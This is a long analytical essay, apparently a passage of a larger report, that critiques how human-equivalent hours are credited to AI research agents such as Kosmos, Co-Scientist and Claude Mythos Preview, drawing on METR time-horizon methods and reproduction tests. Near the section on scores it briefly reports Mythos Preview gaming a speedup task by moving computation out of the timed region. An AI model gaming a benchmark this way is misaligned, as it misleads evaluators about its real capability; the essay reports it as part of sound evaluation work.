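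The standard deviation across runs was 0.85 months. The text of the technical report lists six runs, but a figure caption refers to all seven runs that the report describes. Edison doesn't explain the difference. It may have left out the 35-cycle Alzheimer's run, but that is a guess. Even if a missing run contained twice the average work, including it would raise the mean only from 4.1 to 4.7 months.

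With six runs, the standard 95% confidence interval for the mean is 3.2 to 5.0 months. That interval reflects only how the number of papers and analyses varied between runs. Edison assumed 15 minutes per paper and 2 hours per analysis for every run, so if either figure is wrong, the interval is wrong too.

### How long it takes to read a paper

Academics report spending about twice as long on a paper as Edison assumed. For *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (2015), Tenopir, King and colleagues surveyed staff at five US universities in 2012 about the last article each person had read beyond the abstract. The median reading time was 25 minutes and the mean was 32. The mean is better for estimating a total because a few long readings add many hours. At 32 minutes each, 1,500 papers take 800 hours instead of 375, which brings the estimate for the whole run to 6.5 months.

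Earlier surveys in the same series found a mean reading time of 48 minutes in 1977 and just under 31 in 2005. The figure for scientists and social scientists hardly changed after 2005, so Tenopir and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be near the minimum for reading an article productively. Only about 8% of the staff responded in 2012, and they reported their times from memory. Still, 15 minutes would be right only if they had reported double the true time.

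However, these figures describe articles that people chose to read, and 64% of respondents said they had read theirs with great care. Nobody reads 1,500 papers that way for one project. The scientists and social scientists in the survey read about 264 articles a year, so the 1,500 papers in a Kosmos run would take them more than five years. At 15 minutes per paper, someone who did nothing else would read about 700 a month, and Tenopir and colleagues give 500 a month as an example of an unreasonable survey answer.

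People skim when they have that many papers. *Changes in Scholarly Reading in Finland Over a Decade* (Tenopir, Late and colleagues, 2019) cites studies of website logs in which scholars typically spent only a few minutes on any one site. It also describes how scholars use abstracts, citations and colleagues' advice to avoid unnecessary reading. Suppose a scientist skims 1,350 of the papers for 3 minutes each and reads the other 150 for 32 minutes each. That takes 148 hours, less than half of Edison's 375, and brings the estimate for the whole run to 2.8 months. Edison's 15 minutes per paper may be too high an average for 1,500 papers, even if it may also be too little time to read one properly.

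The count also assigns far more time to a literature search than to an analysis. Each of the 36 literature trajectories covers about 42 papers, which comes to more than 10 hours. A neuroscientist who wanted to know what the gene *Atp10a* does, as in the run on ageing, would probably stop after a handful of papers. If each search took a person 2 hours, the same as an analysis, the run would total 2.3 months.

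Some of the 36 searches probably found the same papers, since they all served one objective. Edison doesn't report how many of the 1,500 papers were unique. If a third were repeats, a person would have only 1,000 to read, and the original estimate would fall to 3.3 months.

### Why each analysis counts as two hours

Rodriques and Hinks matched the 2 hours to METR's time horizons. But a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, not the average length of the tasks people give it.

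Suppose an agent with a 2-hour horizon completes 166 analyses. A person would need 20 minutes for each of 100 of them, an hour for each of 50, and 4 hours for each of the remaining 16. The total is 147 hours, an average of 53 minutes per analysis. Assigning the 2-hour horizon to every analysis would give 332 hours, more than twice as much.

Many of the analyses in a run may have been well within the agent's abilities, because if all of them had been at the limit of what it could do, many should have failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Edison's accuracy check, by contrast, scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the sampled statements that came from data analysis. This evidence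 is weak because Kosmos may have left failed analyses out of its reports, and METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Horizons vary greatly by field. According to METR (2026), horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon for software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a biologist needs for a particular statistical test.

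METR's human times also come from people new to the task, so METR thinks the times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work. A scientist analysing one dataset 166 times would have to learn how it is organised only once. If loading the data and getting oriented took half an hour of each 2-hour analysis, the scientist could skip that step 165 times, which would save 83 hours and bring the estimate for the run down to 3.6 months.

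Two hours could also be too short. An average Kosmos analysis contains about 250 lines of code, so a person reproducing it in 2 hours would have to write, test and understand a line every 29 seconds. An expert might get the same result with far fewer lines, but somebody would have to try it to find out.

Using the horizon also makes the estimate depend on errors in METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 2-hour figure between 0.9 and 4.6 hours per analysis, and the total for the run between 3.0 and 6.5 months.

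Horizons have also grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, though Cotra warns against taking the second number literally. If a new version of Kosmos used one of these models to make the same 166 analyses, and Edison again matched the hours to the horizon, the run would come to 6.9 months with the first model and 13.6 with the second. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models had reached about a working week by November 2026. At 40 hours per analysis, the same run would come to more than three years, although repeating it would take a person no longer than before.

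### Which assumption matters most

The table shows the total in months for different assumptions about reading and analysis. Edison's figure is in the first row.

| Papers a person would read | Time per paper | 0.5 h per analysis | 2 h per analysis | 4 h per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 min | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 1,500 | 30 min | 4.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 150 | 15 min | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
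| 150 | 30 min | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

Reading and analysis each make up about half of Edison's total, so doubling the time for either adds about two months. At 15 minutes per paper, the hours per analysis matter most, because raising them from half an hour to 4 hours adds 3.3 months. But if a paper takes half an hour, as the surveys suggest, the number of papers matters more than the hours per analysis, because reading 150 instead of 1,500 removes 3.9 months.

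The more papers a specialist would read, the more the estimate depends on the reading time assigned to each. Raising that time from 15 to 30 minutes adds 2.2 months for someone who reads 1,500 papers, but only 0.2 for someone who reads 150. An evaluator who can improve just one input should therefore first ask how many papers a specialist would read. If the answer is closer to 150 than 1,500, analysis makes up most of the remaining work, and the evaluator should next find out how long the analyses take.

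### Counting activity instead of results

Even if the hours assigned to each paper and analysis are right, this method credits an inefficient agent with more work. Suppose one agent answers a question with 20 analyses and 60 papers, which counts as 55 hours of work under Edison's assumptions. A second agent uses 80 analyses, half of them repeats, and 600 papers, which counts as 310 hours. The second agent appears almost six times as productive, even though it reached the same answer.

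The total also depends heavily on how long Edison lets Kosmos run. Each cycle contains up to ten tasks, so a 20-cycle run can contain up to 200. The average run contained 202 trajectories, close to that maximum. Before a run started, Edison could have predicted a total of about four months without knowing whether the run would discover anything. An average above 200 also implies that at least one run lasted more than 20 cycles, whereas the poll's 6.14 months is for 20-cycle runs.

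The count assigns a failed analysis the same 2 hours as a successful one. In a run on scarring of the heart muscle, for example, Kosmos tried a method for checking whether two genetic signals share a cause. Many values in the data were stored as zero, which led it to misidentify thousands of genetic variants, and columns conflicted when it merged tables. It abandoned that attempt and found support for its conclusion with another method.

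Repeated runs on one objective raise the total in the same way. Three runs would count as about 12 months of work even if the second and third only made the first run's conclusion more credible.

Mitchener and colleagues give enough information for a rough estimate of how much of a run supports its findings. An average report contains three or four "discovery narratives", each drawing on eight or nine trajectories. If no two narratives share a trajectory, that makes:

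- *fewest* = 3 × 8 = 24 trajectories, or 12% of 202
- *most* = 4 × 9 = 36 trajectories, or 18% of 202

At the average of 3.5 hours per trajectory, this is 84 to 126 hours, or 0.5 to 0.7 months. If some narratives share trajectories, the figure is lower.

Elsewhere in the technical report, however, a run produces three or four *reports*. If each of those contained three or four narratives, a run would have 9 to 16 narratives resting on 72 to 144 trajectories. Those trajectories would make up 36% to 71% of the run, or 1.4 to 2.9 months of work. The first reading seems more likely, because a diagram of the system shows each discovery in its own report, which suggests that "report" and "narrative" mean the same thing, but Edison would have to confirm this.

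The other trajectories may still have been useful, because an analysis that rules out a hypothesis can steer the work towards the right one without appearing in the final report. Human researchers also do work that doesn't appear in their papers. In the US survey, academics had cited or planned to cite only 43% of the articles they read. If a person would need one fruitless step for every useful one, the first reading gives about 1.0 to 1.4 months, still well below 4.1.

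The Alzheimer's run shows how hard it is to decide which work to count. The team preferred the findings from cycle 8 to those from cycle 35. If the tasks were spread evenly across cycles, 77% of the counted work came after cycle 8. However, the team produced the final report from the trajectories of all 35 cycles, so some of the later work may have strengthened it.

### How far the count supports the poll

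The count doesn't use the scientists' poll answers, so it would be the same even if all seven had exaggerated out of politeness. It also shows that the runs contained a lot of activity. A run with only 10 analyses and 50 papers would have come to about 33 hours, making a six-month estimate implausible.

But both estimates depend on how much Kosmos did. The scientists read long reports with links to the analyses, which Edison invited them to open. If they judged the work partly by its volume, unnecessary reading and analysis by Kosmos would have raised both the poll estimate and the count. So we can't tell from the count whether a person would have needed all that activity to reach the same conclusion.

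It is also unclear which estimate came first. The technical report by Mitchener and colleagues presents the count first and the poll as a check on it, while the launch post presents the poll first and the count as support. The order matters because Edison chose the 15 minutes and 2 hours itself, and someone who already knows the poll result is less likely to question assumptions that give a similar answer. There is no evidence that Edison adjusted its assumptions to fit the poll, but it could have ruled this out by publishing them beforehand.

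Small differences in the assumptions would have changed how closely the count agrees with the poll. If Rodriques and Hinks had assigned each analysis the 4 hours they gave for GPT-5's time horizon, the count would have come to 6.0 months, almost exactly the poll's 6.14. If they had instead assumed that a person would read 150 papers, it would have come to 2.1 months, about a third of the poll's figure.

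Estimates with inputs this uncertain can easily agree within a factor of two. The estimate of 4.1 months would have been within a factor of two of any poll result from about 2 to 8 months. In the table of assumptions, 7 of the 12 totals are within a factor of two of 6.14. The count is therefore reasonable evidence against a poll result of five years, but very weak evidence for choosing between three months and six.

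### A better count

An evaluator can improve the estimate without repeating the whole run by hand. This is fairly easy with Kosmos, because each statement in its reports cites a notebook or a paper, and Edison has published the reports for all seven discoveries.

1. Ask the scientist which findings they will use, and trace each one back to the analyses and papers it depends on. Include earlier steps that led to them, even if the final report doesn't cite those steps.
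2. Merge duplicates, so that two analyses of the same question count once and a paper counts once however many searches found it.
3. Choose some of the remaining analyses at random and have specialists who know the data and methods do them without AI while someone records the time. Do the same for a sample of the papers, letting the specialists skim where they normally would.
4. Ask the specialists which other approaches they would have tried first, and add time for those dead ends.
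5. Publish the total for the whole run alongside the total for the findings used, with a range for each.

Suppose that, after the evaluator merges duplicates, the findings a scientist uses depend on 35 analyses and 150 papers. Specialists do 12 of the analyses and take 1.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The 95% interval for the average is then about 0.9 to 2.1 hours, so the 35 analyses would take a person between 30 and 75 hours. If the papers take half an hour each, they add 75 hours, for a total of 105 to 150 hours, or 0.6 to 0.9 working months.

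If the specialists would also have tried one unsuccessful analysis for every useful one, the central estimate rises from 128 to 180 hours, or about a month of work. Timing the 12 analyses takes 18 hours of specialists' work. These numbers are invented, but a modest experiment like this could replace the most doubtful assumptions with measurements.

Publishing every assumption also lets readers correct the ones that don't fit their own work. *Bibby AI* (Jain, 2026) uses a similar method for a tool that helps researchers write and format papers. Jain, who founded the company behind the tool, lists how many minutes each task takes with and without it and how often a researcher does the task, and estimates a saving of 7.6 hours a month. This calculation at least subtracts the time spent using the tool, and Jain labels the results as modelled estimates that still need checking against records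 of use. Jain assumes that a researcher reformats a paper for a new journal or conference every two months, saving 160 minutes each time. A reader who does this only twice a year can change that number, which lowers the total to 6.7 hours a month.

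## Comparing with research that people had already done

Edison's third piece of evidence is the only one for which people had already done the work themselves. An evaluator gives the agent a question that people have answered, checks whether it reaches the same finding, and credits it with the time those people took. Rodriques and Hinks consider this much more objective than their poll. They estimate that the original work behind each of three findings that Kosmos reproduced took about 4 months.

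### What Kosmos reproduced

In the first study, researchers investigated why cooling protects the brain. They had activated neurons that control body temperature in mice. The mice that cooled down had smaller brain injuries, but those kept warm during the same treatment didn't benefit. They then measured small molecules called metabolites in the brains of 17 mice, and found that cooling had changed the ones that cells use to make nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

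Kosmos reached the same conclusion from the same measurements. According to Mitchener and colleagues, nine of its top fifteen metabolites matched those in the original analysis. The fold changes (each metabolite's level in cooled mice divided by its level in control mice) agreed with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

The nine matches out of fifteen are better evidence than the R², because choosing which metabolites matter takes some judgment. A fold change is one average divided by another, so any two correct calculations from the same table will nearly agree. In the run on scarring of the heart muscle, Kosmos's results for 31 proteins also matched a human analysis, with an R² of 0.998, but Edison had told Kosmos which statistical packages to use.

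The second study was about perovskite solar cells, whose performance depends on the air around them during production. Kosmos found, as the original team had, that humidity during the heating step mattered most, and that cells failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. The dataset covered five conditions, so a guess at the most important one would be right one time in five, but it wouldn't give the threshold. Kosmos also found that the cells' current fell as solvent vapour increased. The original team hadn't reported this but later confirmed it, so 4 months may be too low an estimate for this run.

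The third study compared eight maps of the connections between neurons, from five species. The original team found that the number of synapses per neuron and the number of partners each neuron connects to both follow lognormal distributions, in which most neurons have modest numbers and a few have very large ones. They also found that the number of synapses rises with the length of a neuron's branches according to a power law.

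Kosmos reached both conclusions, but it found the power law in seven maps, while the original team found it in all eight. It also wrongly rejected the idea that the distributions have the same shape across species. Its fitted averages correlated with the published ones at 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for partners. The researchers left out two maps from each comparison because the fitted values made no sense, and with at most six maps left, a correlation of 0.46 could easily be chance. Someone has to decide whether a partial match like this should count as the full 4 months.

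### Whether Kosmos could have known the answers

A language model may have read a published finding during training, so the dates matter.

| Study | When the preprint appeared | Could the models have learned it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mice | October 2025, after the run | No |
| Solar cells | 2025, after the models' training cutoff | No, and Kosmos did not open it during the run |
| Connections between neurons | 27 February 2025, before the cutoff | Possibly, though Kosmos did not open it during the run |

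When defending the six-month estimate, Rodriques and Hinks say all three findings were either unpublished at the time of the run or published after the cutoff. This contradicts their post's earlier caveat about the third study. But Mitchener and colleagues reran Kosmos on that study with older models, whose training had ended before the preprint appeared, and it reproduced both main findings. This is good evidence that the findings didn't simply come from the models' training data.

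If the people who set a question already know the answer, they can also easily give some of it away without meaning to, even by deciding which columns of data to include. Eric Landsness, Nicky Evans and Dániel Barabási had each co-written one of the three original preprints, and they helped to prepare the data for Kosmos, design the case studies and evaluate what it found.

The objective for the mouse study included a central result of the original experiments, that the treatment protects the brain only when the animal cools down. The task was to find which changes in metabolism might explain this. The objective for the neuron study was to find "universal principles" that link the measurements, and this wording suggests that such principles exist.

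### What the four months include

Rodriques and Hinks don't explain how they arrived at 4 months. If the figure comes from the question about earlier claims in Edison's questionnaire, it is calendar time that excludes the experiments but includes any weeks when nobody worked on the project. It is also a little surprising that three such different studies all took about 4 months, which suggests that people rounded from memory rather than checking timesheets.

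Suppose one researcher spent half their time on a study for four months. That is 2 person-months, or 348 hours. If they spent 100 of those hours cleaning the data and 60 writing the paper for publication, 188 hours remain, or 1.1 person-months. Two people working full-time for the same four months would have spent 1,392 hours, or 8 person-months, so the true figure could also be higher than 4 person-months.

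Kosmos often started from work that people had finished. For the neuron study, the original team had converted eight public datasets to a common format and corrected their scales, and Kosmos received the resulting tables. Any hours the team spent on that shouldn't count as time Kosmos saved.

Failed attempts are harder to classify. If the original researchers spent a month on a bad method that the agent avoided, that month should count as time saved, because another person starting from the same point might have lost it too. But if the researchers used what they learned from the failure to improve the dataset or the question, the month shouldn't count, because the agent was building on that work.

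### Selected runs and easy checking

The instructions for the solar-cell run warn that Kosmos "previously miscalculated" one measure of the cells' performance, and say which values to use if there is a conflict. So Kosmos had worked on these data before, and a person had found an error and written a rule to prevent it from happening again. The mouse study was one of the three whose preliminary runs had gone in different directions. Edison hasn't said how many runs it made for each reproduction.

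Kosmos can make different discoveries when it runs again on the same input. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of reproducing a finding that took people 4 months. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. An evaluator who reports only the successful run credits Kosmos with 4 months, but the average over all runs is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months.

A finding is also much easier to check when the answer is known. The team checked the three reproductions by comparing the output with the preprints, but for the new finding about ageing neurons, they needed further analyses of three datasets and began laboratory experiments. A scientist who knows the answer can also spot the right claim among the 75 to 100 in a typical write-up, whereas with a new question, any of them might be the important one. A reproduction can therefore help to estimate unaided time, but it will underestimate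 the assisted time for a new question.

### The "decade in two days"

The best-known comparison of this kind involves Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents built on the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Live Science reported the result under the title *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts the system's two days with the researchers' "most of a decade", and says that having the answer at the start would have saved them years.

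The microbiologist José Penadés and the structural biologist Tiago Costa, both at Imperial College London, study stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by using parts from viruses. Some of these stretches make a virus's head, which carries the DNA, but not the tail needed to enter another cell. Each type of tail fits only certain bacteria, yet this DNA had reached many species. Penadés's group discovered that the heads leave the cell without tails and then attach to loose tails from different viruses.

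Before publishing their result, the group gave Co-Scientist the research question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements use tails from diverse viruses. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system had received only the question, an introduction and a list of references. The group had kept the result secret because of a pending patent, so Co-Scientist is very unlikely to have seen it.

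Critics pointed out that much of the answer was already public. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal tails from viruses, and the system received that paper. At the time, the group thought an element could only take tails from a virus infecting the same cell. Penadés accepts that the pieces were available. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* quotes him as saying, "Everything was already published, but in different bits". Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information in this way.

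However, the material didn't make the answer obvious. The microbiologist thinkmicrobe notes in *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a commentary on the experiment, that the group gave the same background to seven other AI systems and none of them suggested that the heads interact with tails. According to Kowatek, some systems failed even when they had the paper containing the answer. But Co-Scientist had days to work, while the other systems had minutes.

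The decade is the weakest part of the comparison. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés explained that the group had the relevant data for years but assumed that every particle leaving a cell already had a tail. The breakthrough came when a student deleted dormant viruses from a bacterium one at a time. Removing one of them stopped an element from spreading even though the element remained active. This suggested that one virus could activate the element while another supplied the tails.

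The years therefore measure how long a mistaken assumption lasted in a laboratory that was also doing other things. A newcomer without that assumption might have had the idea in an afternoon, or never. The time it takes to come up with an idea unaided varies so much from person to person that one group's history is weak evidence of how long another would need.

Co-Scientist also produced only part of the result. It proposed the interaction with tails and suggested two of the right proteins to study, but it didn't explain that the parts join up outside the cell. When the team asked how the process would work, Penadés found the reply useless. The researchers had also done the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, which Co-Scientist can't do.

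Suppose a laboratory spends three years looking for the right idea and two years proving it. An agent that supplies the idea on the first day saves three years. If the agent instead supplies a list of five ideas with the right one fourth, and each wrong idea takes six months to rule out, the laboratory spends a year and a half ruling out the first three and saves only a year and a half.

Costa, a member of the Imperial group, first asked Co-Scientist about an unsolved question in his own field. It produced five plausible hypotheses, but testing even the top one would have taken many months, so Penadés suggested a question the group had already answered. He later called it a perfect test because all the pieces were available, and said that both Google and his group had been lucky. The question may have suited the system unusually well, so this success can't show how often Co-Scientist would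 save a laboratory years.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports three biomedical tests of the system, including the match with the unpublished result. In the other two, on leukaemia and liver fibrosis, laboratory experiments supported some of its new suggestions. Those tests are closer to how a scientist would use the system, but nobody had already found the answers by hand, so there is no human research time to compare against.

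### Unpublished problems as tests in 2026

A test of Claude Mythos Preview led to a much smaller estimate. Anthropic gave outside partners an early version of the model, and one test used an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, while the older Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Nobody had timed a person finding these insights, so the testers used the times people took on a simplified version. They estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the four insights.

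A 40-hour week is 0.23 months on Edison's scale. The estimate is indirect, but it covers only the insights the model found, and the testers explained where it came from. They warned that this task might be especially easy to automate, because it had a clear goal and gave fast feedback. But the model had too little time to run many experiments, so it might have done better with more time.

Some early claims about Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when Anthropic followed them up. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The same problem can arise in any test of rediscovery, and the agent should not get credit for the person's share of the idea.

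In February 2026, mathematicians ran a larger test called the First Proof challenge. It consisted of ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia got the best result, solving six within the week allowed. Because the list of problems was fixed, everyone can see the failures as well as the successes.

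An agent that solves six problems out of ten may have done less than 60% of the work, because the problems it fails to solve may take people longer. Suppose that six problems take mathematicians 20 hours each and the other four take 100 hours each. An agent that solves only the six easier ones has done 120 of 520 hours of work, or 23%. Similarly, four of five insights may account for much less than 80% of the time a person would need for the whole machine-learning task.

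### How to run a fair comparison

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison before the human research begins.

1. Choose several studies that will remain unpublished until the test is over. Include any that find nothing, so that the test doesn't consist only of questions with interesting answers.
2. Have the researchers keep timesheets from the start, with separate entries for choosing the question, collecting data, cleaning it, analysing it, following dead ends and writing.
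3. Save a copy of the data and background papers when the analysis begins. Have someone write the agent's objective then, before anyone knows the result, and count only the human hours after that point.
4. Decide in advance how many times to run the agent and what counts as a match. Ask scientists who didn't work on the study to judge the matches.
5. Report every run, including preliminary ones, along with any help that people gave between runs.

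Suppose an evaluator follows this plan for five studies and runs the agent three times on each. The credit per run is the logged hours multiplied by the share of runs that matched.

| Study | Hours people logged | Matching runs | Credit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3 of 3 | 120 h |
| B | 200 | 2 of 3 | 133 h |
| C | 260 | 1 of 3 | 87 h |
| D | 300 | 1 of 3 | 100 h |
| E | 420 | 0 of 3 | 0 h |
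| Average | 260 | 7 of 15 | 88 h |

If the evaluator published only one successful run for each of studies A to D, the agent would appear to do 220 hours of work per run, or 1.3 months. Counting all 15 runs gives 88 hours, or 0.5 months. The agent matched the shorter studies more often and never matched the longest one. That study took 420 hours, less than half of the 1,044 hours in Edison's six-month figure, so an evaluator who wanted to test that figure would need to include longer studies.

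## Timing people on comparable work

An evaluator who can't find suitable finished research can pay people to do some work and time them. If people do the same tasks as an AI without its help, their hours show how long the work takes unaided. If they do some tasks with AI and others without it, the comparison also includes the time they spend prompting the AI and checking and fixing its output.

### How METR derives a time horizon

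METR's time horizons, which Edison used to set its two hours per analysis, come from timing people on the tasks that an AI attempts. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks, and later enlarged the set to 228. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure:

1. METR writes a task, with instructions and a program that scores the answer. The shortest tasks take people seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
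2. Skilled professionals attempt the task against the clock, typically about four of them. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people finish in 60, 90 and 240 minutes, the task's length is ∛(60 × 90 × 240) = 109 minutes. Someone who gives up after five hours doesn't count.
3. The AI attempts each task several times, with the same instructions. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes.
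4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β shows how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α ÷ β.

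Suppose the fit gives an agent α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, just over two hours. On the same curve, its chance of completing a task is 86% at 16 minutes, 80% at 26 minutes and 24% at eight hours. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the agent is reliable on two-hour tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with length for tasks longer than those in the set.

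### How far to trust the longest horizons

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate precisely where its ability ends. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could turn an estimate of 14.5 hours into 8 or 20. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

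The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few successful attempts, or none it could use, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common among the long tasks. METR also ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task looks shorter than it is if only the quickest people finish it.

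In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the model that Faisal says reached about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The working-week figure therefore depends largely on people judging how long a task would take, as Edison's six-month figure does, although a programming task with clear instructions is probably easier to judge than a neuroscience project.

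METR's older tasks are also tidier than most real work, because each has a clear goal that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI and Google's published data on their internal work. Faisal reports that Naam's figures for real tasks, at an 80% success rate, were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived the extrapolations from another index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Some may also come from tasks that were impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

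In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scientists need similar judgment to decide which analysis is worth running next, so a model with a one-week time horizon on programming tasks can't necessarily do a week of independent research.

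### When evaluators attach hours to a score

Some tests produce a score instead of a success or failure, and evaluators then decide how many hours of human work a given score represents. Anthropic does this for several AI research tasks in its system card for Mythos Preview. In one task, the model has to speed up a program that trains a language model. Anthropic counts any speedup above fourfold as 4 to 8 hours of human work. Mythos Preview made the program 52 times as fast on average.

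The system card gives hours for only one level of improvement on this task, a fourfold speedup, so nobody can tell from it how long a person would need for a 52-fold speedup. If the time grows in proportion to the speedup, a person would need 13 times as long, which is 52 to 104 hours, or up to two and a half weeks. But improvements to a program often build on each other, so it's just as reasonable to assume that every doubling of its speed takes equally long. Fourfold is two doublings and 52-fold is 5.7, which gives only 11 to 23 hours. If each doubling is harder than the last, the answer could be months.

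In another task, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy computation on a chip. The system card gives three levels for this task, and the hours are far from proportional to them.

| Improvement in the kernel's speed | Hours Anthropic assigns | Hours if proportional to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1 | 1 |
| 200× | 8 | 50 |
| 300× | 40 | 75 |

Anthropic's estimate of human time rises by 7 hours between 4× and 200×, then by 32 hours over the much smaller step from 200× to 300×. Near such a step, small changes to the test can change the estimate a lot. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 427× with an experimental one. The same model therefore falls short of the 200× mark for a working day with one scaffold and passes the 300× mark for a working week with the other.

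A very high score can also come from cheating. In some attempts at the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation out of the timed part of the program. Anthropic found and excluded these attempts, but a 52-fold result from a person would deserve the same suspicion.

Anthropic designed the tasks to rule abilities out. A model that fails them probably can't speed up AI research much, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model can. Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one, but Anthropic's staff listed managing ambiguous, week-long tasks among its main weaknesses.

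### One long task or many short ones

The mismatch between a high score and a long project resembles the disagreement between Edison and METR. Rodriques and Hinks argue that time horizons are too simple, citing Kosmos and their earlier literature search agent, PaperQA2, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. PaperQA2 could write well-cited Wikipedia articles with better than human accuracy. Writing one would take a person far longer than the 4 to 15 minutes METR estimates as GPT-4o's time horizon.

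METR defines a task as one coherent unit that nobody could easily split into independent pieces. By this definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could finish them all in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An article with 50 citations is closer to the maths problems because a separate search can support each statement, although somebody still has to make the statements fit together.

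Kosmos falls somewhere in between. The tasks within a cycle run in parallel, but the world model lets later cycles build on earlier ones. On Edison's assumptions, an average task would take a person about 3.5 hours. Ten people working side by side could do one cycle in roughly that time, and 20 cycles in

20 × 3.5 = 70 hours each,

compared with about 700 hours for one person working alone. The longest chain in which each step depends on the one before is therefore about 70 hours, or 0.4 months. It may be shorter, because each discovery in a report draws on only eight or nine trajectories. Even if those nine ran strictly in sequence, they would come to about 32 hours.

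A chain of dependent steps that would take a person 32 hours would still be far longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR estimated for GPT-5, so Edison's argument could still hold. To support it, Edison would have to show that each result needed the previous one and that a person would need 3.5 hours for each step.

Errors also matter more when tasks depend on each other. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each task right, ten independent tasks produce nine good results on average. If each of the ten depends on the one before, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. A laboratory with 166 routine analyses needs an agent that can handle the volume, and human-equivalent time gives some indication of that. For a project that changes direction with every result, a time horizon is more relevant, provided somebody has measured it in the right field. Rodriques and Hinks are right that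 the length of work an agent can do depends strongly on the kind of task, as METR's own figures for different fields show.

### METR's second trial with developers

Neither a horizon nor an hour-equivalent includes the time people spend working with an AI. To measure that time, METR began a second trial in August 2025. In its first trial, AI had slowed experienced developers down. The second trial's 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task (METR, 2026).

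| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did, and by more than these figures suggest, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

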